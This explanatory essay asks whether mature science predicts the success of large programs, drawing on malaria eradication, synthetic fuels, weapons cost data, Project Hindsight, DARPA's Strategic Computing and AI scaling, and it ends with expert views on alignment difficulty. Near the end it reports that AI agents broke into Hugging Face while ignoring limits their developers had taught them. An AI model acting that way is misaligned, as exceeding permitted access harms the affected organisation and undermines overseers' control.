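Whether the science was mature is debatable, because fission was well understood but materials that could survive inside such a reactor were not. Still, the designers of 1956 predicted that their bomber would fall short before anyone built it, as mature science is supposed to allow. When science is good enough to show that a design won't work, more effort helps only if someone finds a better design or material.

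### Malaria eradication

In 1955 the World Health Organization launched a campaign to end malaria worldwide. Scientists had known for more than fifty years that mosquitoes spread the disease. The insecticide DDT, sprayed on the inside walls of houses once or twice a year, killed mosquitoes that rested there, and trials had shown that the spraying could stop transmission.

A mathematical model by the British malariologist George Macdonald helped explain why spraying worked so well. The parasite needs about ten days to mature inside a mosquito before a bite can pass it on. Let *p* be the chance that a mosquito survives one day. If nothing else changes, the number of new cases that each case causes is proportional to

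*p*¹⁰ / (−ln *p*)

The numerator is the chance that a mosquito survives ten days, and dividing by −ln *p* accounts for how long it then continues biting. If spraying lowers daily survival, *p*, from 0.9 to 0.7, the result falls from about 3.3 to 0.08, a 42-fold drop. Halving the number of mosquitoes would only halve transmission.

The same arithmetic shows why one method could not work everywhere. A 42-fold drop in transmission eliminates the disease where each case had been causing 20 others, because each then causes about 0.5. But in parts of tropical Africa, each case could have been causing 200 others, and the same drop would leave about 5, enough for the disease to keep spreading. The calculation also assumes that mosquitoes rest on sprayed walls and that DDT still kills them.

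*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that planners assumed they had all the necessary knowledge and needed no further research. Critics had objected in 1955 that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa. Resistance to DDT had appeared in Greek mosquitoes in 1951, and the campaign's supporters cited this resistance as a reason to hurry. By 1960 scientists had confirmed that some malaria parasites resisted chloroquine, the main drug. *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history* (Baird, 2019) attributes the failure to excessive reliance on DDT and chloroquine, with no alternatives ready.

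The campaign also ran short of money. By most estimates it cost more than $1 billion, much of it from the affected countries. The United States had provided over 85 percent of WHO's special malaria account but stopped contributing in 1963. Sri Lanka, once a model program, went from fewer than 20 cases that year to an epidemic of more than half a million by 1969. Nájera and colleagues point out that its monitoring system had failed to react to four years of clear deterioration. Of 75 recorded malaria resurgences worldwide, 68 resulted at least partly from weakened control programs, while 24 involved resistant mosquitoes or parasites.

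WHO gave up on eradicating malaria within a fixed period in 1969. The campaign had permanently eliminated the disease from many regions, although most of them already had effective control programs. In slides published by Japan's Cabinet Office, the malaria researcher Brian Greenwood lists the lack of any serious effort in Africa among the reasons for failure. The science was therefore mature for some countries but not for the worldwide goal. Unlike the physics Apollo relied on, it could also become out of date, because each year of spraying favored the mosquitoes that DDT did not kill.

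### Fuel from coal

Synthetic fuels are the clearest case in which the chemistry was already known. In 1913, Friedrich Bergius patented a way to turn coal into liquid fuel (Gerali, 2019, *Synthetic Fuels*), and German factories used it on a large scale during the Second World War.

After the Iranian Revolution cut oil supplies in 1979, President Carter proposed an $88 billion corporation to replace imported oil, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*. In 1980 Congress set up a smaller version, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, to offer companies loan guarantees and guaranteed prices. Its original budget was $20 billion and its target was 500,000 barrels a day by 1987, according to the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group that calls the corporation a "boondoggle". Rothberg (1983), an analyst for Congress, described the government's synthetic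 fuel programs as part of the largest such effort to date.

The U.S. Synthetic Fuels Corporation's effort depended on oil staying expensive. *The Death of Synfuels*, published in Resources, reports that companies began to withdraw when prices softened in mid-1982. Oil fell from about $35 a barrel in 1981 to under $15 in 1986. The corporation also suffered from infighting and mismanagement, but better management could not have prevented the fall in oil prices. Congress took back most of the corporation's money in December 1985, and the corporation closed the following April, far short of its target.

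The technology worked at the Great Plains project in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas. The plant met its production criteria for commercial operation, according to GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985), but its owners defaulted on a federally guaranteed loan of $1.54 billion because energy prices were too low. It went on producing gas for decades under new owners, who did not have to pay the full cost of building it.

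This is strong evidence that mature science does not guarantee success, but the corporation mainly subsidized factory construction and involved little research. Abandoning the target may also have been sensible once oil was cheap.

### Other explanations

Good management could explain why NASA found its engine faults on the ground while the Soviet bureaus found theirs in flight. Clear goals could explain why Apollo did better than the nuclear bomber, whose purpose changed every year or so. A lack of sustained funding could explain why malaria returned to places that had nearly eliminated it. A program may also need a goal that stays worth reaching, and synthetic fuel was no longer worth pursuing once oil was cheap.

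These explanations are as easy to fit to known results as settled science is. People tend to call management good when a program succeeds, and Congress is more likely to keep funding a program that is making progress. The explanations also have exceptions. The Manhattan Project's original purpose was to get the bomb before Germany did, but it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 because it was close to finishing and the war with Japan was still going on.

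### Ten programs in one table

The table sorts the ten main programs by how people usually describe their science, and by whether they reached their original goal.

| | Reached the goal | Did not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mature science** | Manhattan Project, Apollo, Human Genome Project | Soviet lunar program, German uranium project, nuclear bomber, malaria eradication, synthetic fuels |
| **Open science** | None | War on cancer, magnetic fusion |

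Three of the eight programs with mature science succeeded, and neither of the two with open science did. Ten programs are too few to show that mature science raises the odds of success, though the result is consistent with that claim. If success were unrelated to the maturity of the science, the chance that both programs with open science would be among the seven failures is (7/10) × (6/9), or 47 percent.

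Several of the labels are also doubtful. The physics of the plutonium bomb was incomplete when work on it began, and if that puts the Manhattan Project in the "open" row, the German project belongs there too. The nuclear bomber and malaria eradication may also belong there, since the bomber lacked suitable materials and there was no method for eradicating malaria in tropical Africa. One could also count the war on cancer as a late success, or leave out the German project and fusion because they were never crash programs.

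| How the programs are classified | Success with mature science | Success with open science |
|---|---|---|
| Usual descriptions | 3 of 8 (38%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Both atomic projects count as open | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Nuclear bomber and malaria count as open | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| All four of these count as open | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Usual descriptions, but cancer counts as a success | 3 of 8 (38%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
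| Usual descriptions, without the German project and fusion | 3 of 7 (43%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

Programs that started with mature science had a success rate anywhere from 50 percentage points higher to 12 points lower than other programs, depending on judgments about which reasonable people differ. Even a 50-point gap would arise by chance about one time in six. But in every row of the table, the success rate with mature science is well below 100 percent. To argue that mature science is sufficient for success, one would have to explain away both the Soviet lunar program, as underfunded, and synthetic fuels, as not really research.

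The sample would be biased even with more careful labels. The five failures with mature science are in the table because they failed despite what was known, so we can't use their number to estimate how common such failures are. The table probably includes too few failures with open science, because governments turn down many proposals whose science looks weak and quietly end others after a few years, and few people write histories of those. The open-science programs that become famous had unusual support, such as Mary Lasker's campaign for cancer research.

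One genuine counterexample refutes the claim that settled science guarantees success, so how the cases were selected matters much less for that claim. Estimating the odds of success, however, requires a list of programs chosen without regard to fame or outcome.

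## Counts across many programs and inventions

Two kinds of study offer larger samples than the ten famous programs. Government auditors have compared dozens of weapon programs whose technology differed in maturity at the start. Other researchers have traced hundreds of the ideas behind finished inventions back to their sources.

### Technology readiness levels

The auditors use technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA introduced in the 1970s and later extended to nine steps.

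| Level | What someone has shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle exists |
| 2 | The principle has a possible use |
| 3 | The key idea works in an experiment or analysis (proof of concept) |
| 4 | The main parts work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | The main parts work together in conditions like those of real use |
| 6 | A prototype works in conditions like those of real use |
| 7 | A prototype works in real use, for example in flight |
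| 8 | The finished system passes its tests |
| 9 | The finished system works on actual missions |

Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) want every critical technology to reach level 7 before full development of a weapon begins. The Defense Department accepts level 6.

GAO made its case in 1999 with a few examples. The Comanche helicopter began development with several technologies at technology readiness level 3, and its development cost roughly doubled. A Hughes satellite began with its new solar cells at level 6 and a Jaguar car began with its voice controls at level 8, and neither overran. But an attack helicopter is a much more ambitious product than a solar panel or a voice control, which may also explain the difference.

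### Cost growth in weapon programs

GAO has since assessed the Pentagon's largest programs every year. The 2005 edition of its *Defense Acquisitions* covered 54 of them. In programs that began with mature technologies, research and development costs grew by an average of 9 percent and the delay was 7 months. In the others, costs grew by 41 percent and the delay was 13 months. In the 2006 edition, which covered 52 programs, costs grew by 4.8 percent in the mature group and 34.9 percent in the rest.

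These gaps are large, but they rest on very few mature programs. In 2005 only about 15 percent of programs, or eight at most, had begun with all their critical technologies mature. If one of those eight had doubled in cost, a simple average cost growth of 9 percent would have become about 20 percent. The 2006 figures add little independent support, because GAO was mostly assessing the same programs a year later. By 2008 GAO found no program in its assessment that had met its standards for technology, design and production throughout development.

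A program cited as a success or failure can also look different a few years later. In 2005 GAO contrasted the F/A-22 fighter with JASSM, an air-launched missile. The fighter's technology had matured late, and its costs and schedule had grown badly. The missile program had reached each stage with the right knowledge and had barely overrun. The fighter entered service that December. Within about two years the missile had failed a series of flight tests, and its cost had risen enough to force a review of whether to cancel it.

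A peer-reviewed test only partly supports GAO. Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, examined changes in cost and schedule during the last phase of development. Programs that followed the guidance on technology maturity had shorter delays, but not smaller cost increases. Programs with more mature designs, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, had smaller changes in both cost and schedule. Finished drawings depend on engineering work already done, so this result is better evidence about preparation than about science.

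In 2026 GAO found that almost half the programs on a fast-track route, meant to deliver something usable within two to five years, had entered it with immature technologies. According to Air Force Times, that was 18 of 40 programs between 2018 and 2025, some of them below level 3. Shelby Oakley, a GAO director, said, "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster." She may be right, but confirming it would require a comparison with the 22 programs that began with mature technologies.

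### What these comparisons measure

A readiness level records what people have demonstrated, which is closer to the maturity of tools than to the maturity of science. Lunar orbit rendezvous was at level 2 or 3 when NASA chose it in 1962, although Newton's laws covered it completely. The F-1 engine reached level 9 without anyone fully explaining its instabilities. Sanger's sequencing method was in daily use in 1990 but was too expensive for sequencing the human genome, and readiness levels don't measure cost. The Manhattan Project and Apollo would both have failed GAO's test when they began.

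Cost growth is also different from failure. A program that overruns by 41 percent has usually still produced a weapon, as the F/A-22 program did. Cost growth also depends on the first estimate. A $1.4 billion program overruns by 40 percent if its managers estimated $1 billion, but not at all if they estimated $1.4 billion. Cost growth is therefore a poor measure of success but a fair measure of whether planners could predict what a design would need, which is part of the definition of mature science.

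Ambition may also explain some of the gap. Katz and colleagues noted that the military may deliberately choose less mature technologies to gain a new capability or guard against future threats. Such a program would probably overrun more than a modest upgrade, even if both started at the same readiness level.

### Project Hindsight

In the 1960s the Defense Department studied what its research spending had produced, and *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports the results. Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 recent weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Minuteman missile, a cargo aircraft, a torpedo and a howitzer. They listed what each contained that its predecessor had not, then used interviews and files to trace each novelty to its origin. They documented 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and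 the work that first showed it was feasible. This was perhaps a third to a half of the events they could have found.

| What the work was for | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Science directed at a defense problem | 7% |
| Science directed at some other practical problem | 2% |
| Undirected science | 0.2% |
| General defense technology, such as transistors or rocket fuels | 27% |
| Technology for a proposed or early-stage system | 41% |
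| Technology for a system already in engineering development | 20% |
| Technology not aimed at defense | 3% |

Undirected science, which researchers do to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem, accounted for only one or two of the 710 events. The counting seems to have been fairly reliable. When two teams separately studied the same torpedo, the longer list of events included about 90 percent of the shorter one.

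The choice of what to count is easier to criticize. Every event had equal weight, so a discovery behind the transistor counted the same as a better part for one missile. The teams classed all eight transistor events as directed science because the work was done at Bell Telephone Laboratories, a company laboratory with practical aims. The project's director warned against drawing conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research. Many scientists objected anyway, and AIP's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reports that federal officials were considering a similar investigation of basic research.

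### The reply from the National Science Foundation

*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced the histories of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in computer memory), and matrix isolation (a way of trapping short-lived molecules for study). The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, commissioned the study. About 70 percent of the key events were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge without special regard for its use.

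| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| What counted | Advances over the previous system, including those made during development | Key research up to the first introduction |
| Share from undirected or non-mission research | 0.2% | About 70% |

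The usual explanation for the disagreement is that Hindsight's teams did not look back far enough. The TRACES figures allow a rough check. Of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were non-mission, and about 70 percent of those happened more than 20 years before the innovation. If the older events were excluded, about 21 non-mission events would remain, along with at most 30 others. The non-mission share would still be at least 21/51, or about 41 percent, so the shorter period explains part of the difference, but far from all of it.

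Definitions explain some of the remaining gap between Hindsight and TRACES. A company physicist's semiconductor research might count as non-mission in TRACES, which classified work by the researcher's motive, but as directed in Hindsight. Yet even if Hindsight had counted all its science as undirected, the undirected share would have risen only to 9 percent. The choice of cases probably explains most of the rest. Replacing one missile with a better one takes many small improvements, while the first electron microscope depended on fairly new physics. Hindsight's method also excluded any science that the older missile had used.

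Each sponsor got findings that suited it. This does not show that anyone distorted the evidence, but the categories left plenty of room for judgment, and in TRACES a different team classified the events for each innovation.

### Heart and lung medicine

In 1976 the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar study in *Science*. They asked doctors to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, such as open-heart surgery, then picked 529 articles that they judged essential to those advances. Of these articles, 41 percent reported work done without a clinical goal, and 62 percent reported basic research. The figures differ because some basic research was aimed at a medical problem.

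This study became a standard argument for funding basic biomedical research, but it has not held up well. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reports that Jonathan Grant of the research organization RAND and his colleagues found the method ambiguous. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, an essay critical of animal experiments, quotes them calling the original study "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". Using a revised method, Grant's team classed between 2 and 21 percent of research as basic.

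The new figures may be no more accurate than the old ones. Grant's group also cited an analysis of clinical guidelines in which only 8 percent of the research was basic. But guidelines mostly cite trials of treatments, and a report on a heart drug trial need not cite the chemistry that made the drug possible. An analyst who follows citations back only a step or two will miss most of the older science, much as Hindsight's teams did by starting in 1945.

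### Old science and new knowledge

Although their headline findings were opposite, Hindsight and TRACES both fit the view that applied programs draw mainly on science that is decades old. In TRACES, most of the non-mission research was done more than 20 years before the innovation appeared. The Hindsight report notes that uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and Ohm's law in the 20 systems would far outnumber the recent events. Undirected research done since 1945 could take 20 years or more to be used in a weapon, when it was used at all, compared with a median of nine years for directed science.

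Neither TRACES nor Hindsight supports the stronger claim that everything must be known at the start. In TRACES, about 15 percent of the non-mission events came in the last ten years before the innovation, so a ten-year program could not have counted on them when it began. Hindsight's teams found that 41 percent of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60 percent of those behind the Minuteman II, happened after development had started.

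In three cases, the Lance, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 cargo aircraft, officials approved development after being assured that the necessary knowledge was in hand, but the event records showed that it was not. The project's director blamed engineers' habit of extrapolating from past experience, which becomes riskier as designs become more advanced. All three systems still entered service. They mostly lacked technology rather than basic science, so they are better evidence that programs can start without mature technology than that they can start without mature science.

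A more serious limit is that all these studies of origins began with successes. So did a later series by Chait, Lyons and colleagues, who traced the technology in a tank, a helicopter and two missiles that the US Army had put into full production. A study of successes can show that they used old science, but not whether failures did too. Fusion researchers, for example, also relied on Maxwell's equations. Hindsight's director left failures out because they were hard to define, citing the Navaho, a long-range cruise missile that never became operational but was "a most prolific source of useful technology" for other programs.

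## Whether maturity could be judged beforehand

People may call a program's science mature because the program succeeded. Nearly all the maturity labels in the comparison of ten programs came from people who already knew the results. A historian who knows that the plutonium bomb worked may treat the gaps in the physics of 1942 as a detail, but would probably have called them fatal if the bomb had failed. If so, hindsight would account for some of the apparent link between mature science and success.

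### Experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as having been more predictable once one knows it. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, with four possible outcomes. The accounts covered a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta, and two patients in psychotherapy. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, but each group was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

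In one test, students who did not know the result gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons. Reading an outcome made it seem more likely in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The shift was still 9.2 points when he asked other students to answer as if they did not know the result, and 8.7 points when he asked students to guess the answers of people who did not know.

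The outcome students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. On a seven-point scale, students who read of a British victory rated the importance of British officers having learned caution after early defeats at 5.8 on average. Students who read of a Gurka victory rated it at 4.1. Someone who knows that the atomic bomb worked might similarly give too much weight to the theory of 1939 and too little to the measurements still missing in 1942.

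Later studies mostly support Fischhoff, but the effect is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher probability than do about 65 percent of people who don't know it. Effects were smaller for real events and case histories than for almanac-style questions.

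Recent replications of Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), by Chen and colleagues, found an effect of 0.60 among 890 people. *Hindsight Bias* (2025), a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference and a pooled effect of only 0.12. Scientists may be less prone to hindsight bias about their own work. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Those who had registered their plans in advance found their results no more or less expected than those who had not.

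A shift of ten points could easily change the judgment of a borderline case, and at least four of the ten programs were borderline, though it is too small to make Newton's laws look unsettled. Reading more history may not correct the error, because most historians also knew how the programs turned out. Meuer (2022) notes that researchers have found hindsight bias even in Wikipedia articles. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help.

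### Forecasts made before the result

Forecasts from the time avoid this problem, because the people who made them could not know the outcome.

| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Ernest Rutherford: anyone who expects power from transforming atoms is "talking moonshine" | Fission discovered in 1938, first reactor in 1942 |
| 1939 | Niels Bohr: separating enough uranium would take a factory the size of the country | Enough for one bomb by August 1945 |
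| August 1955 | Homi Bhabha: a method of controlled fusion within two decades | No fusion power plant yet |
| December 1960 | A panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers: a Moon landing around 1975, for $26–38 billion | 1969, for about $25 billion |
| April 1961 | Wernher von Braun: a Moon landing in 1967 or 1968, with a crash program | 1969 |

Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, was right about the method he had in mind. Physicists were then firing protons at atoms, and so few hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. He did not foresee a chain reaction, and nobody yet knew of an element that could sustain one. If a government had asked him in 1933 whether to build an atomic power plant, "no" would have remained good advice for several years.

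The Manhattan Project employed about one in 500 American workers at its peak, so Bohr was right that the task was enormous but greatly overestimated its size. His remark is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the physicist Edward Teller, who recalled it after the war.

Bhabha, an Indian physicist, made his prediction as president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy. He said that somebody would find a method, so he knew that an essential piece was still missing when he predicted a date. Few people could have known better in 1955, when physicists had little evidence about how quickly a large plasma would lose heat.

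Experts disagreed about Apollo. Robert Gilruth, who led NASA's work on crewed flight, recalled being aghast when he heard Kennedy's deadline. But a NASA planning group under George Low had reported early in 1961 that a landing would need no invention or breakthrough. That was broadly correct, although the F-1 engine was nearly an exception. The advisers' date of 1975 did not assume a crash program, so it does not contradict von Braun's forecast. Von Braun wanted to build the rockets, but his forecast was off by only a year or two.

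Several experts warned in 1971 that cancer research lacked the basic science it needed, and they were right. Some people can therefore judge maturity beforehand, which counts against the view that it is only a label people apply afterwards. But we can't tell from these examples how often experts judge it correctly. Rutherford's remark is famous because it was so wrong, and few people remember forecasts that came true. An expert who called every field immature would also have been right about cancer.

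### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The clearest case of a government overestimating the maturity of a field comes from AI. In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan to develop machine intelligence for military use. The program lasted ten years and cost about $1 billion. DARPA chose three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The needs of these applications would guide research on vision, speech, language and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists).

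DARPA had reasons for confidence. Nilsson (2013), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, writes that expert systems, image understanding and speech understanding were all "showing great promise" by the early 1980s, and that computer hardware was improving dramatically. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes DARPA as expecting "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out complex missions.

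Two of the program's founders disagreed about how to organize it. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build up the general technology, while Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted applications with target dates. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper thought a "technology base" meant little to outsiders unless DARPA could say what the technology would do and when. His approach made the program easier to defend in Congress, but it committed researchers to applications before anyone knew whether the methods could support them.

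In 1985 the test vehicle followed a road at about 3 kilometers per hour, and within two years it reached about 20. It could not handle open country, which the plan had called for, and DARPA soon ended the project. In 2005, 22 years after the plan, five driverless vehicles completed a 212-kilometer desert course in a DARPA competition.

Levin and Maas describe the initiative as pursuing what people now call AGI, and argue that DARPA wrongly believed it was "on the runway", the stage at which massive funding can complete the work. Gwern is a little more cautious in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the program's main history, and judges that the results were mixed and the time was "not yet ripe" for many of the goals. DARPA was right that machine intelligence needed far more computing power, but many of the methods it planned to run on the new computers were inadequate.

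### The verdict of 2020

The best prospective test available is Levin and Maas's own judgment of AI, because they published their verdict and reasons in 2020. They thought it most likely that AGI still needed basic research before a huge government project could produce it. A second possibility was that the necessary ideas already existed, and that systems like OpenAI's language model GPT-3 needed only more data, computing power and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A third was that a single late discovery would produce AGI suddenly, without any period in which heavy spending helped.

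Levin and Maas relied mainly on the behavior of well-informed people. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a complete plan for AGI. Five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research, yet no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion a year. Levin and Maas reasoned that somebody would have paid for AGI if it were within reach.

Gwern reached a different conclusion about the same system, arguing in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that neural networks, the kind of program behind GPT-3, would keep gaining new abilities as they were made larger. Gwern admitted being surprised that GPT-3, more than ten times the size of any earlier network, had not run into diminishing returns.

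Levin and Maas had estimated that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year, which they thought was effectively out of reach for private companies. But in January 2025 Microsoft said it would spend about that much on AI data centers in one fiscal year, though part of the money was for serving paying customers rather than pursuing AGI.

The systems also changed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that language models can now operate computers, carry out research projects and begin to extend scientific knowledge. He has a stake in the claim, but he also uses it to argue for caution. He attributes the progress mainly to more computing power.

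Whether Levin and Maas were wrong depends on what counts as basic research. One of the biggest advances after GPT-3 was training models to work through a problem in steps before answering. Pachocki says the first results that convinced him this would scale came in mid-2023. If the advance required a missing scientific idea, Levin and Maas were right in 2020, and researchers filled at least one gap within three years. If it was a problem that enough well-paid computer scientists were bound to solve, AI may already have been on the runway, since Levin and Maas's second possibility allowed for such problems. Pachocki is closer to the second reading, because he sees most new algorithms as discoveries made while building larger systems. Nobody can settle the matter yet, because experts still disagree about whether AGI exists or how near it is.

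Their argument from investors' behavior has held up less well than their conclusion. Investors' caution in 2020 reflected what people believed before they had absorbed GPT-3's results, and those beliefs changed within a few years.

### Spending ahead of theory

Developers did have one useful law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text falls smoothly as computing power grows:

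error ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power reduces the error by about 11 percent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Three years later OpenAI reported predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. Developers could therefore estimate some aspects of a larger model's performance before paying to train it, much as fusion researchers predicted confinement from formulas they had fitted to smaller tokamaks.

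But developers cannot tell from a lower error which new tasks a model will be able to do, or how it will behave. Pachocki calls the science of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, "still nascent", and says that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI. By the definition used earlier, the science was mature for predicting a model's average error but not for predicting most of what users care about.

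If the goal was simply much more capable AI, heavy spending succeeded even though the science was immature. This is good evidence against the claim that a large program always needs mature science. It is weaker evidence about crash programs, because companies mostly raised their spending in stages as each larger model worked, and they could sell the results along the way. DARPA promised specific machines within ten years and had no comparable law to show that its methods would keep improving.

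### Scoring launch documents blind

A fairer test would have people judge each program's science without knowing how the program ended.

1. Researchers list every program above a set size in a given period, including forgotten and canceled ones.
2. For each program, they collect plans and criticisms from before the main funding decision, and remove names and other clues.
3. Several raters independently score the documents on fixed criteria. They also say whether they recognize the program, and the researchers drop the scores of those who do.
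4. A separate team, which has not seen the scores, judges whether each program reached its original goal.
5. The researchers compare the two sets of judgments, allowing for differences in budget and ambition.

Famous programs would be almost useless for this, since most raters would recognize the atomic bomb from a single paragraph. The test would also need many cases. If high-scoring programs succeeded half the time and low-scoring ones a quarter of the time, researchers would need about 55 programs in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

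The table applies five possible criteria to DARPA's 1983 plan, with 0 to 2 points for each. The first two concern the underlying science. The other three, adapted from signals that Levin and Maas proposed, concern how easily a program can use more people and money. These scores only illustrate the method, because anyone who knows how the program ended cannot score it blind.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
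|---|---|---|
| Someone has shown the main effect on a small scale | 1 | Expert systems worked in narrow fields, but machine vision was unreliable outdoors |
| Planners can calculate what performance a given effort will buy | 0 | They estimated the computing speed that vision would need, but had no evidence that this speed would be enough |
| The plan divides the goal into subproblems | 2 | It separated vision, speech, language, expert systems and hardware |
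| Main bottlenecks have several possible solutions | 1 | There were several computer designs, but few ideas for general vision |
| Tests give quick results | 2 | Engineers could see within minutes whether a vehicle stayed on the road |

DARPA's plan gets 5 points out of 6 for how easily it could use more resources, but only 1 out of 4 for its science. A total of 6 out of 10 would make the plan look moderately ready and hide the weak science, which mattered most. DARPA could divide the work neatly because it assumed its list of subproblems was complete. Raters should therefore score the science separately, and researchers should decide how to weigh the two scores before they look at any outcomes.

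## How alignment researchers judge the state of their science

Hindsight cannot distort expert opinion about alignment research, because nobody yet knows whether the research will succeed. But self-interest can, since many of the people who know the field best work for companies that sell AI, and others work for organizations that raise money by warning about it. Experts also mean different things when they call alignment "hard".

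### Olah's scale

Much of the debate uses the chart mentioned earlier, which Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted in 2023. It marks five levels of difficulty along a line: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is an unsolved question in mathematics about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The chart shows each school of opinion as a spread of probability along the line. Olah has written that views at Anthropic average out to roughly "a uniform prior over possibilities", meaning that every level of difficulty is about equally likely. He said this was because there was no real evidence on the question yet.

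The marks on this chart rank the total difficulty of the problem, whatever its source, so "Apollo" does not mean settled science. A researcher who places alignment at Apollo expects an enormous amount of work, but may also expect some of it to depend on new discoveries.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides Olah's line more usefully, by which technique would be enough. At level 2, developers only need to reward the answers people prefer. At level 4 they need scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Up to level 7 they can still learn from experiments, though some of these would be dangerous. At level 8 bad behavior appears too suddenly for experiments to help, so researchers have to understand how systems generalize before they build them. An alignment program could therefore succeed with immature science only below level 8.

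A 2026 post, *How hard a problem is alignment*, estimates the work behind each mark on the chart. The figures are rough because the author got them from AI models.

| Problem | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million |
| Settling P versus NP | 6,000–60,000 |
| Alignment research so far | 3,600–27,000 |

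P versus NP is further along the chart than Apollo, although it may take less than a fiftieth of the work. The author concludes that, beyond Apollo, the chart measures how much a problem depends on a new way of thinking, which a government cannot simply buy.

The author also guesses that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done. If researchers have worked about 10,000 person-years so far, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000, a few times what steam engine safety took and a small fraction of what Apollo took. But this estimate assumes that the remaining work resembles the work already done. In 1937, scientists who believed they were cataloging elements heavier than uranium could have made a similar but meaningless estimate.

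### Researchers who think current methods may be enough

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He had worked at the nonprofits FAR.AI and Redwood Research. He argues that language models learn what people value from the human writing they train on, so developers do not have to teach those values by trial and error. He also thinks developers can fail many times and recover. New models are expensive and improve gradually, so he does not expect any one model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

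David Dalrymple, a program director at the British government's research agency ARIA, has moved part of the way toward this view. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, if alignment research makes no further progress, from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. He had found current models more aligned than he expected, and he is optimistic about using weaker, trusted systems to supervise stronger ones. His estimate implies that current methods will probably suffice, but a 5 percent chance of extinction would still be enormous, so more research is still worthwhile.

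Neither man had an obvious financial reason to say this. Garriga-Alonso gave up a job in the field, and Dalrymple has promoted a research agenda aimed at mathematical safety guarantees, which look less urgent if ordinary methods work.

Both gave these opinions before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the agents obeyed one limit by not trying to trick people, but ignored others that developers had taught them in different settings. The models had learned something about acceptable behavior but did not apply it consistently. The incident is evidence against the claim that current training is enough, but it fits Garriga-Alonso's other claim, that developers can survive failures and learn from them.

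### Solvable, but untested where it matters

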